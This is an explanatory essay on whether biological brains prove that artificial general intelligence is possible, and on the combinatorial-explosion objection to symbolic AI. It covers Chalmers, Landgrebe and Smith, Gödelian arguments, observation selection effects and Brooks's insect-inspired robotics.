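# Biological brains as a proof of concept for artificial general intelligence, and the problem of combinatorial explosion

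## What is being argued, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Two arguments about whether anyone could build one seem to conflict. Those who think it possible often point to the brain, a physical thing that already perceives, acts and, in humans, thinks across many fields. They treat the brain as an existence proof, or proof of concept, which is an actual case showing that something is possible, but not how to build it or how hard that is. Sceptics point to combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. They argue that a general agent would face so many combinations of facts and actions that certain kinds of machine could not cope. Leonid Perlovsky and some other authors call this difficulty "combinatorial complexity".

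### The two arguments

The existence-proof argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Brains are physical systems.
2. Brains are intelligent.
3. So some physical systems are intelligent.
4. Whatever physical organisation makes a brain intelligent, people could in principle build a system with that organisation, or with another that does the same work.
5. So a built physical system could be intelligent.

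The argument depends most on premises 1 and 4. People who think the mind is not physical will reject premise 1, and people who think living tissue does something no artefact can copy will reject premise 4. The conclusion does not cover when or how artificial general intelligence could be built, or what it would cost.

Alan Turing reasoned along these lines in 1948. According to *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks's 1991 essay on the history and methods of AI, Turing thought that a thinking machine must be possible because engineers could already imitate "any small part of a man". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gives a recent version of the argument in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. He calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" of general intelligence, and says that nobody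 will know for sure that a system is fully general until it can do everything that the brain's architecture can do.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a bolder argument in 2010, which the Alignment Forum's page *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* sets out in steps. A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain's neurons and connections to reproduce what it does. Chalmers argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be AI, so "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long. Defeaters are catastrophes such as a nuclear war. Chalmers's version specifies a method and a rough date, and a reader can doubt both and still accept that a built system could be intelligent.

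The explosion argument runs as follows:

1. A general agent must deal with combinations of facts and with sequences of actions, in whatever field it finds itself.
2. The number of these combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts and the length of the sequences.
3. A symbolic agent decides what to do by searching through the combinations.
4. No machine can search through so many.
5. So no general symbolic agent can work.

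Premise 2 is arithmetic, so a defender of symbolic AI will dispute premises 3 and 4 instead, because a program doesn't have to search every combination. A heuristic, meaning a rule that directs a search to promising options without a guarantee of finding the best one, may eliminate nearly all of them. The sceptic must then also claim that no set of heuristics is good enough across all the fields in which a general agent has to act, which is much harder to establish than the arithmetic.

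Both arguments can be sound. Some built system could be intelligent even if a particular family of designs cannot be generally intelligent, since brains may belong to a different family. In that case the explosion argument is useful advice about what not to build. The two conflict only if the sceptic widens premise 3 from symbolic agents to all machines, including machines that learn. The explosion argument then also covers the brain, a physical system that faces the same combinations. Either the brain is less general than it looks, or it relies on answers that are merely good enough, or one of the premises is false.

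### Brains, symbols and plans

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, depending on what it receives, sends a signal on. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical, and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to respond. An animal stores much of what it learns by strengthening some synapses and weakening others. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. In engineering, a controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor signals into movement, and the word also fits the corresponding part of an animal.

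Symbolic planning means choosing actions by describing the world in discrete symbols and searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. Suppose a robot in the living room has to fetch a cup from the kitchen. Its program holds a list of facts: the robot is in the living room, the cup is on the kitchen table, the kitchen door is shut, and the gripper is empty. It also holds a list of actions, each with its conditions and effects. "Pick up the cup" requires the robot to be at the table with an empty gripper, and afterwards the cup is in the gripper and no longer on the table. The goal is also stated as a fact, that the person in the living room has the cup. Before the robot moves, the program tries out sequences of actions on its description of the world until it finds one that makes the goal true: go to the door, open it, go to the table, pick up the cup, go back, and hand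 it over.

That plan has six steps. If the robot could do ten different things at each step, there are a million possible six-step sequences and a trillion twelve-step sequences. The number of possible situations also grows quickly. Four facts that may each be true or false allow 16 situations, and forty allow more than a trillion.

Shakey, a mobile robot built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, worked roughly this way. It sensed its surroundings and built a model of them, and a planner then worked inside that model. *Foundations of artificial intelligence* (Kirsh, 1991) describes the general design of such programs as a knowledge base of statements about some field and an inference engine, a fairly simple program that draws conclusions from those statements.

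A symbol is one kind of representation, and the difference is important in this dispute. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) explains representations as entities inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often things outside it. Representations need not be words or sentences. A pattern of activity across a group of neurons can stand for the direction an animal is facing, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer stands for a temperature. Symbols are representations that an agent can also take apart and recombine. In Kirsh's example, a man named John knows that the pen is on the desk. If he has separate concepts of pen, desk and "on", he can also think of the pen on something else, or of something else on the desk. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) likewise describes concepts as the recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought, and counts them as mental representations.

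An animal could therefore have representations without symbols, and evidence that an insect lacks a symbolic plan doesn't settle whether it has an inner map or compass. Free recombination lets John think of a pen on a roof, where nobody has ever seen one, but it also makes the number of possible thoughts explode.

Researchers disagree about how far human thinking consists of operations on symbols. Kirsh reports that a large part of the AI community took cognition to be inference over knowledge. If this is right about people, then they are general symbolic agents, and the human brain is a counterexample to the explosion argument. In a weaker form of the view, a system acts as if it were inferring, but the reasoning is already built into fixed procedures. A brain that works this way might avoid search altogether.

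Top-down and bottom-up describe the direction in which information flows. Bottom-up processing starts from sensory signals and works towards something more general, from edges to a shape to a cup. In top-down processing, a goal, an expectation or prior knowledge affects how the system interprets those signals, as when someone looking for a cup recognises one from a bit of handle behind the kettle. Brooks applies the same terms to research strategies. Traditional AI was top-down because it started from thought and reason, while Brooks and like-minded researchers worked bottom-up, starting from physical robots that carry out tasks in the world.

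### How fast problems grow

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². It is exponential if the number of steps grows like a fixed number raised to the power n, such as 2ⁿ. For the robot, n could be the number of true-or-false facts, and each new fact doubles the number of situations.

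| n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about thirteen days to complete 2⁵⁰ steps and about 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe, to complete 2¹⁰⁰. Faster hardware helps very little, since a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

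P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not there is a quick way to find one. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a very long search to complete but can be checked at a glance once finished. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A problem is intractable if no method solves it in polynomial time.

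Most specialists believe that P and NP are different, which would make every NP-hard problem intractable, but nobody has proved it. Intractable does not always mean fully exponential. The standard NP-hard problem 3-SAT asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a whole list of conditions on three variables each. For almost three decades, many researchers assumed that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. An OpenAI model refuted this assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows slightly more slowly than n, which still leaves the running time far from polynomial, and that the algorithm does not improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman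 problem of finding the shortest round trip through n cities. The best methods for that problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. The algorithm has no practical effect on 3-SAT either, because Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough for any computer to hold.

All these classifications concern the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on the instances that actually occur. Mole gives the example of Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling blocks together. Certain questions about the best way to play are NP-hard, but the proof relies on sequences of blocks designed to be hard. It doesn't show how difficult near-optimal play is on the random sequences that players meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*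 points out other ways in which the boundary between polynomial and exponential is only a rough guide to difficulty. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful, and for many NP-hard problems a fast method finds an answer within a fixed factor of the best one. An argument that no agent could do a task because it is NP-hard therefore has to show that the agent meets the hard instances and needs exact answers to them.

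### The dispute since the 1950s

Symbolic AI took shape at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist there, a program that proved theorems of logic by searching a tree of subgoals and using heuristics to prune it. According to Brooks, this success made heuristic search the dominant idea in a still tiny field. Some of the pioneers knew that search takes exponentially longer on bigger problems, but computers improved so quickly that researchers could keep enlarging their search spaces and feel they were making progress.

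The criticism peaked in the 1970s. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence does not consist of following formal rules. A year later, a report by the mathematician James Lighthill for the British government's science funders blamed combinatorial explosion for much of the field's disappointing results. In the mid-1980s Brooks took insects as a model and began to build robots that act without a central symbolic plan. Connectionists, who worked with networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons, also broke with the symbolic tradition. In Kirsh's comparison, they denied that reasoning is the core of cognition and put learning at the centre, whereas researchers who modelled thought as logic believed they could study knowledge first and add learning later.

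Today's leading AI systems descend from the connectionists' networks and learn most of their abilities from data. They are helped by an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a learning system makes before it sees any data, which let it generalise from few examples. Learning can also narrow a search. Hassabis describes how AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. By October 2026, AI had also gone much further in mathematics, once the domain of symbolic programs. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in a single evening, that its AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it attempted, and that none of the results helps to settle whether P equals NP. Some sceptics now apply the explosion argument to learning itself, arguing that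 the number of possible behaviours among which a learner must find a good one also explodes.

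## What does the existence of the brain prove about machines?

Hassabis, who calls the human brain the only known existence proof of general intelligence, also describes it in Hassabis and Manyika as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has enough time and memory. He has no doubt that foundation models, the large trained networks behind current chatbots, will be the backbone of any future AGI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that human intelligence is general in the first place, but suppose that Hassabis is right about that. The brain then shows that general intelligence can exist, which is a long way from showing that a foundation model could have it. People who appeal to the brain tend to run four claims together:

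1. Intelligence is physically possible. This follows from the brain's existence if the brain is a physical thing and its physical workings produce the intelligence.
2. A computer can be intelligent. This also requires that a computation can do whatever in the brain matters for intelligence. A stomach is physical too, but a computer model of a stomach digests nothing. Defenders of this claim have to hold that thinking is more like adding, where a machine that performs the right operations really does add.
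3. Human engineers can build an intelligent machine. A suitable program could exist in principle without anyone ever finding it, so this claim needs a method, such as copying a brain, imitating evolution or training a network on data. Parents produce new brains all the time, but they don't design them.
4. Engineers can do it soon. This needs evidence about the pace of research, and the brain is no help there.

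The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote this comparison as typical optimism. The comparison is fair, but people watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

### The argument from emulation

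Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues for a version of the fourth claim. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, so his conclusion is about something close to AGI.

His first premise is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain.

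Chalmers gives two reasons for the second premise, that people will be able to emulate the brain before long. The first is that computers can simulate the physics of the brain's smallest parts as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of the parts is an emulation of the whole. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to this progress.

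The third premise, that an emulated brain would be AI, is nearly true by definition. Chalmers defines emulation as simulating internal processes in enough detail to reproduce "approximate patterns of behavior", and if people are intelligent, a machine that behaves approximately as they do is intelligent too.

Most of the difficulty is in the second premise, which combines claims 2 and 3. Even if a computer could calculate the physics of a brain to any accuracy, someone would still have to measure the brain and build a large enough computer. Chalmers allows plenty of time for this, since by "before long" he means within centuries. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answers the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who thought the brain might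 be too complex to emulate on this schedule. Chalmers expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allows another century for any remaining structure that matters and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admits these are rough guesses. Researchers have made a start with computer copies of fly brains.

Other critics reject the third premise. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. This is reasonable for judging what machines can do, but it leaves open whether they would be conscious. Three commentators worry that a machine would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied in 2012 that engineers can put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or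 simulate the brain's surroundings along with the brain.

A critic of the first premise can argue that something non-physical affects what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical changes behaviour in a way that no machine could reproduce. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

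### Does a machine have to copy a brain exactly?

Some critics object that computers cannot perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, which is far simpler than a brain. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially. Suppose an error grows tenfold every second. If someone measures the starting angle to within a billionth of a degree, the simulation may be off by a whole degree after nine seconds, and soon afterwards it will no longer predict where the real pendulum is. Measuring the angle a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only three seconds.

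This is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the simulation is for. No simulation can predict exactly where a particular double pendulum will be in a minute, but an ordinary laptop can reproduce the irregular way double pendulums swing and flip over. Two real double pendulums built to the same design would also diverge within seconds, and both would still be genuine double pendulums.

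If brain activity is chaotic, an emulation of a woman's brain will not say exactly what she would have said. But she might have said something else herself if a few molecules had started in different places, and she would have been no less intelligent. An AGI needs human abilities, which it can have without reproducing what any particular person would say or do. Chaos would prevent an emulation from being intelligent if intelligence depended on details too fine for any simulation to preserve. But anyone who claims this would have to explain how the brain itself preserves those details despite the constant thermal motion of its molecules.

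The same critics make a better point when they say that a thing's existence doesn't prove it could exist in a different form. Claim 2 therefore needs its own argument.

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have a much more developed argument that AGI is impossible, which they set out in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of that book, gives its structure, which in outline is this:

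1. AI is the use of mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.
5. So AGI is impossible.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, responds differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that a computer can emulate such a system only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

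Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely mainly on the idea that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a game multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 0.9, so almost every individual gambler loses about 5 percent a round in the long run. Machine learning relies on the assumption that the situations a system encounters in use will have the same distribution as those in its training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings never keep to a fixed distribution, so no sample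 of past behaviour could be good enough to train an AGI.

They are materialists, and they do not claim that a brain's workings would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. So they have to answer the argument that brains are physical and computers can simulate anything physical. In its strongest form, this argument relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. (The physicist David Deutsch, who proposed it, had a quantum computer in mind.) Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

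- The principle is a conjecture, and nobody has proved it. This is true, and it means that claim 2 is less secure than claim 1.
- To apply the principle to a brain, someone would need the equations and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and for the brain's surroundings as well. This is a strong reason not to expect a particle-by-particle copy. Chalmers's emulation, however, needs only enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. If neurons are the right level of detail, there are fewer than 10¹¹ of them to model. Nobody yet knows whether they are.
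- Even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events, and it would be no better at forecasting an open environment. But a living person also follows only one course of events and forecasts badly. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they say that human brains have it. An exact simulation of a brain would respond just as adequately, so by their own definition it would be intelligent.

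Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, disputes the book's third and fourth premises. When the book says mathematics "cannot" model complex systems, he argues, this could mean either that nobody currently knows how to do it or that it is logically impossible. The book's argument depends on the second meaning, and Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But they do not derive a contradiction, as Turing did from the assumption that such a program exists. Instead, they survey today's mathematics and find it inadequate. They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the hope of a revolution, to which Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

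Rapaport answers the third premise by distinguishing emulating a task, which means doing it the same way internally, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Most AI researchers would be content with simulation. Human intelligence also covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within it. People drive cars, hold conversations and miss puns with very incomplete models of the world, so it is unclear why a machine would need a perfect one. Rapaport compares the book's argument to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

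The reply to the third premise seems to me the more damaging one, because today's leading systems are not emulations of brains at all.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that such systems will fail on sequences absent from their training material, and they discount high benchmark scores because test questions often leak into the training data. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 had no published solutions to leak. These results count against the prediction but don't refute all of it, because mathematics is a more orderly environment than a street or a conversation.

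### Does Gödel's theorem show that minds are not machines?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use mathematical logic to argue against claim 2. A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if no contradiction can be derived in it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system". If the system could prove the sentence, the sentence would be false and the system would contradict itself. So the system cannot prove the sentence, which is what the sentence states, and the sentence is therefore true.

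Lucas (1961) argues in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that every machine working by definite rules corresponds to a formal system. A consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas argues that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so the person is not that machine. Engineers could add the sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever has one that it cannot prove. Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way. Lucas replies that this is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to say which machine it is.

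The argument's main weakness is the condition that the machine is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the person has to know by other means that the machine is consistent before declaring its Gödel sentence true. Raatikainen (2020) explains in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that people can be confident that basic arithmetic is consistent, but for the strongest theories of infinite sets, the only evidence may be that the theory seems to make sense and that nobody has found a contradiction so far.

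A person who could always tell whether a system is consistent could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes and has been open for centuries. They would add the conjecture as an axiom to a weak system of arithmetic and judge whether the result is consistent. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and the system can prove this by calculation, which contradicts the axiom. If the conjecture is true, there is no contradiction.

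Raatikainen concludes that Gödel's theorems refute only the view that people know with mathematical certainty both which formal system matches their own reasoning and that this system is consistent. Someone can believe that the mind matches some formal system without claiming to know which. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf similarly argued in 1967 that the system might be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence. Gödel himself concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve.

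Penrose's 1994 version is meant to avoid the difficulty, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets it out. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so I know that F is sound, and so is F combined with the assumption "I am F". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this combined system is true. But the combined system cannot prove that sentence, although by assumption it captures everything I can see. This is a contradiction, so no such F exists.

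Chalmers and others reject the step in Penrose's argument that assumes we know our own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem from 1879 to 1890. Penrose answers that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott finds this notion too vague to support the argument.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) offers a more recent challenge, arguing that the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger than genuine consistency, and that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that matters for the derivations it actually produces. Lucas could answer that he needs only one true sentence that the machine cannot prove, and the Gödel sentence is still one. A more serious problem for him is how a person knows that the machine is consistent.

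Even if a Gödel argument succeeded, much of the case for AGI would still hold. Lucas grants that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate all of it. Penrose thinks the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can calculate. Chalmers points out that engineers might then build a device that uses the same processes. Claim 2 would be false, but claims 1 and 3 could still be true.

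### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's second argument doesn't depend on copying a brain. Its first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and its second is that if evolution could do it, people can produce AI before long. People have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacks, so they should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers suggests adding to both premises that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic who rejects the first premise then has to believe in non-mechanical processes, supernatural help or extraordinary luck.

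It is hard to rule out that human intelligence evolved by luck, because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Imagine a universe with a million planets that have life. If intelligence evolves easily, it appears on 500,000 of them, and if it evolves only by a fluke, it appears on one. Suppose someone thinks the two cases are equally likely, then notices that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Everyone in a position to notice this lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the observation is certain in both cases and the odds stay at 50:50. A visitor from outside who picked a planet at random and found intelligence there would learn far more, because this is 500,000 times as likely if intelligence evolves easily.

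The calculation assumes that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers who actually exist, which philosophers call the Self-Sampling Assumption. Some add the Self-Indication Assumption, that one's own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. With this addition, if all civilisations are the same size, the odds move from even to 500,000 to 1 in favour of the easy case, because it has 500,000 times as many observers. This would rescue the evolutionary argument with hardly any biology. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, the Self-Indication Assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the assumption, but such worries, along with those about complexity, led him to make the evolutionary argument secondary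 to the one from emulation.

Intelligence that evolved separately is evidence under either assumption. Observers will always find that every step needed for their own intelligence happened among their ancestors, but this doesn't guarantee that they will also find intelligent octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The line leading to crows split from the human line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

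Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation to show how to weigh such evidence. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The same calculation applies to tool use in animals outside the human lineage.

The evidence from octopuses and crows only partly avoids the selection effect. These animals share with humans an ancestor that already had neurons, and such nervous systems may have evolved only once, by a fluke. They also evolved on the same planet, which may be unusually favourable. An octopus brain might work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program cannot be extended to most other tasks. And no other species has independently reached the human level, although this is weaker evidence than it seems,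 since the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

The timing of evolution gives some information about the later steps. Shulman and Bostrom use an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and only those who succeed are heard of. Among them, each very hard lock takes about the same time on average, even if one would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is also about that long on average. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for somewhat more than another billion, which leaves room for only a few extremely improbable steps. Hanson calculates that with seven such steps, only 21 percent of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The model also implies that at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the six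 million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. It cannot rule out a single extremely improbable event, such as the emergence of the first nervous system.

Even if the evolution of intelligence did not require unusual luck, repeating it on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of this computation, since much of evolution's selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. That might reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or of 10²⁵, and they found no good way to tell. Training a network on data avoids the need to repeat evolution, but the brain's existence cannot show how much this method will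 achieve. Hassabis, in the conversation with Manyika, calls it an open empirical question whether larger foundation models will be enough for AGI, and says he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were needed.

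## Why did Rodney Brooks argue that AI should start from insects?

The brain shows that intelligence is possible, but it leaves open where an engineer should begin. Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposed starting with simple but complete animals. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) calls human beings "an existence proof of the possibility of intelligent entities" and adds that many animals are intelligent to some degree. An insect can cross rough ground, find food and escape from a predator, which was more than any robot of the 1980s could do. Brooks wanted to build robots that were complete at roughly that level, then add abilities one at a time and test each version in ordinary rooms with people walking around.

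He made the case in that paper and in two others from 1991, "Intelligence without representation" (written by 1987) and "Intelligence Without Reason". Most AI researchers at the time worked on one part of intelligence, such as vision or planning, and expected somebody to join the parts later. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical article that shares its main title with Brooks's paper, quotes his objection that human-level intelligence is "too complex and little understood" for anyone to divide correctly yet. Someone who builds a whole creature, even a simple one, soon finds out if the parts don't fit.

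### The argument from evolutionary time

Brooks supports this order of work with a list of dates:

| Arrival | Years ago, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million |
| Insects | 450 million |
| Mammals | 250 million |
| Primates | 120 million |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
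| Agriculture | 19,000 |
| Writing | less than 5,000 |

Some of these dates differ from current estimates. Our own species, for example, is only about 300,000 years old, which makes the human share of the history of life even smaller. On Brooks's figures, 87 percent of that history had passed before the first insect, and humans have been around for the last 0.07 percent. He infers that language, problem solving and reason are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By this essence he means the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. That ability took most of evolutionary history to develop, so he thinks it must be the harder part.

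The 87 percent figure is a poor guide to robotics, because most of that time passed before there were any animals, while evolution was improving cells rather than eyes and legs. By Brooks's own dates, the first insects appeared only 100 million years after the first vertebrates, but 450 million years before us. If elapsed time measured difficulty, the step from early vertebrates to insects would be easier than the step from insects to humans.

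A fairer comparison starts with the first animals, which sensed and moved for more than 500 million years before anyone spoke a language. The human line took only about six million years to get from an ape's abilities to ours. This still favours Brooks's argument, but a step that took little time was not necessarily easy. An ability may appear late simply because it brought no advantage earlier. In Hanson's model of the locks, even a very improbable step can look quick, so the step from ape to human could also have been very lucky. Evolution also began that step with an ape's brain. A small change to such a brain may be enough to produce reasoning, but this is little help to an engineer who is starting from a robot insect.

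Brooks considers another explanation for the same dates, that evolution may have sped up because symbols had evolved. If so, AI researchers can skip the slow early stages and start with symbols. He answers that robots relying on symbols performed worse than robots built his way. This is a reasonable answer, but the evidence comes from engineering, and the dates fit both explanations. Brooks also warns against copying animals too closely, since they evolved through modifications to whatever already worked, and some of their structures may be useless leftovers.

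### Who does the abstraction?

Brooks's main objection to symbolic AI is that researchers did the hard part of the problem by hand, before the program started. In a standard test problem, a monkey is in a room with a box, and some bananas hang out of reach. The program receives a few facts about where the monkey, the box and the bananas are, and it finds the solution of pushing the box under the bananas, climbing up and grabbing them. But the programmer has already decided that only these three things are worth mentioning, that the monkey can climb on one of them, and that the pattern on the wall doesn't matter. A real monkey has to get all this from the light that enters its eyes. "Intelligence without representation" argues that this kind of abstraction is the essence of intelligence, and that researchers were leaving only the easy part to the machine.

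Brooks argued that no single list of facts would serve every task. He therefore rejected the defence that symbolic AI relies on a sensible division of labour, in which other researchers will eventually build a vision system that supplies the facts. If the monkey wants to know whether the bananas are rotten, it needs their colour and smell, not the position of the box. Brooks also doubted that computer vision would ever produce complete descriptions of realistic scenes. Vision systems that learn from data have since become far better than he expected, but the right description still depends on the task.

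Engineers had also done some of the abstraction for Shakey, the robot at SRI, by preparing its rooms. Brooks describes evenly coloured, carefully lit walls with dark rubber baseboards, so that a simple program could find the corners and use them to correct the robot's estimate of its position. The rooms were empty except for a few large blocks and wedges, each face painted a different colour to make the edges easy to see. Even so, Shakey and similar robots were extremely slow. They spent most of their computing time perceiving the room and building a model of it, and relatively little on planning.

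Brooks argued instead that "the world is its own best model". If a robot stores the fact that a cup is on the table and someone moves the cup, the stored fact is wrong until the robot detects the change and corrects it. A robot that looks again whenever it needs to find the cup has no stored fact to correct. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, but the robot must sense the right things often enough. This approach works only for what the robot can sense at that moment. Looking again will not show what is in a closed cupboard or what would happen if the robot pushed a vase off a shelf. Kirsh's reply to Brooks concentrates on tasks that depend on such absent objects and possible events.

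A self-driving vehicle project, sponsored by the American military research agency DARPA in the early 1980s, gave Brooks some independent support. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but they often got the road absurdly wrong. Under pressure to give working demonstrations, teams at the company Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon University dropped the model. Their new programs picked out the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully. The Carnegie Mellon team was not persuaded, however, and went back to complete world models for its next robot.

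Brooks says that he rejects only explicitly stated goals and the traditional kind of representation, in which each object has its own symbol. Many readers thought he wanted robots to have no representations at all, but a layer of a robot's controller may still contain a partial model of whatever matters to its task. His example is Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game. A traditional program would give every bee in the game a name, such as Bee-27, and keep track of each one. Pengi represents only "the bee that is chasing me now", whether or not it is the same bee as two minutes ago.

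### How the subsumption architecture works

Brooks called his controller design the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour. Each layer is a network of finite state machines, simple devices that are always in one of a few states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The machines send each other small numbers along fixed connections. They share no memory, and no central machine controls them.

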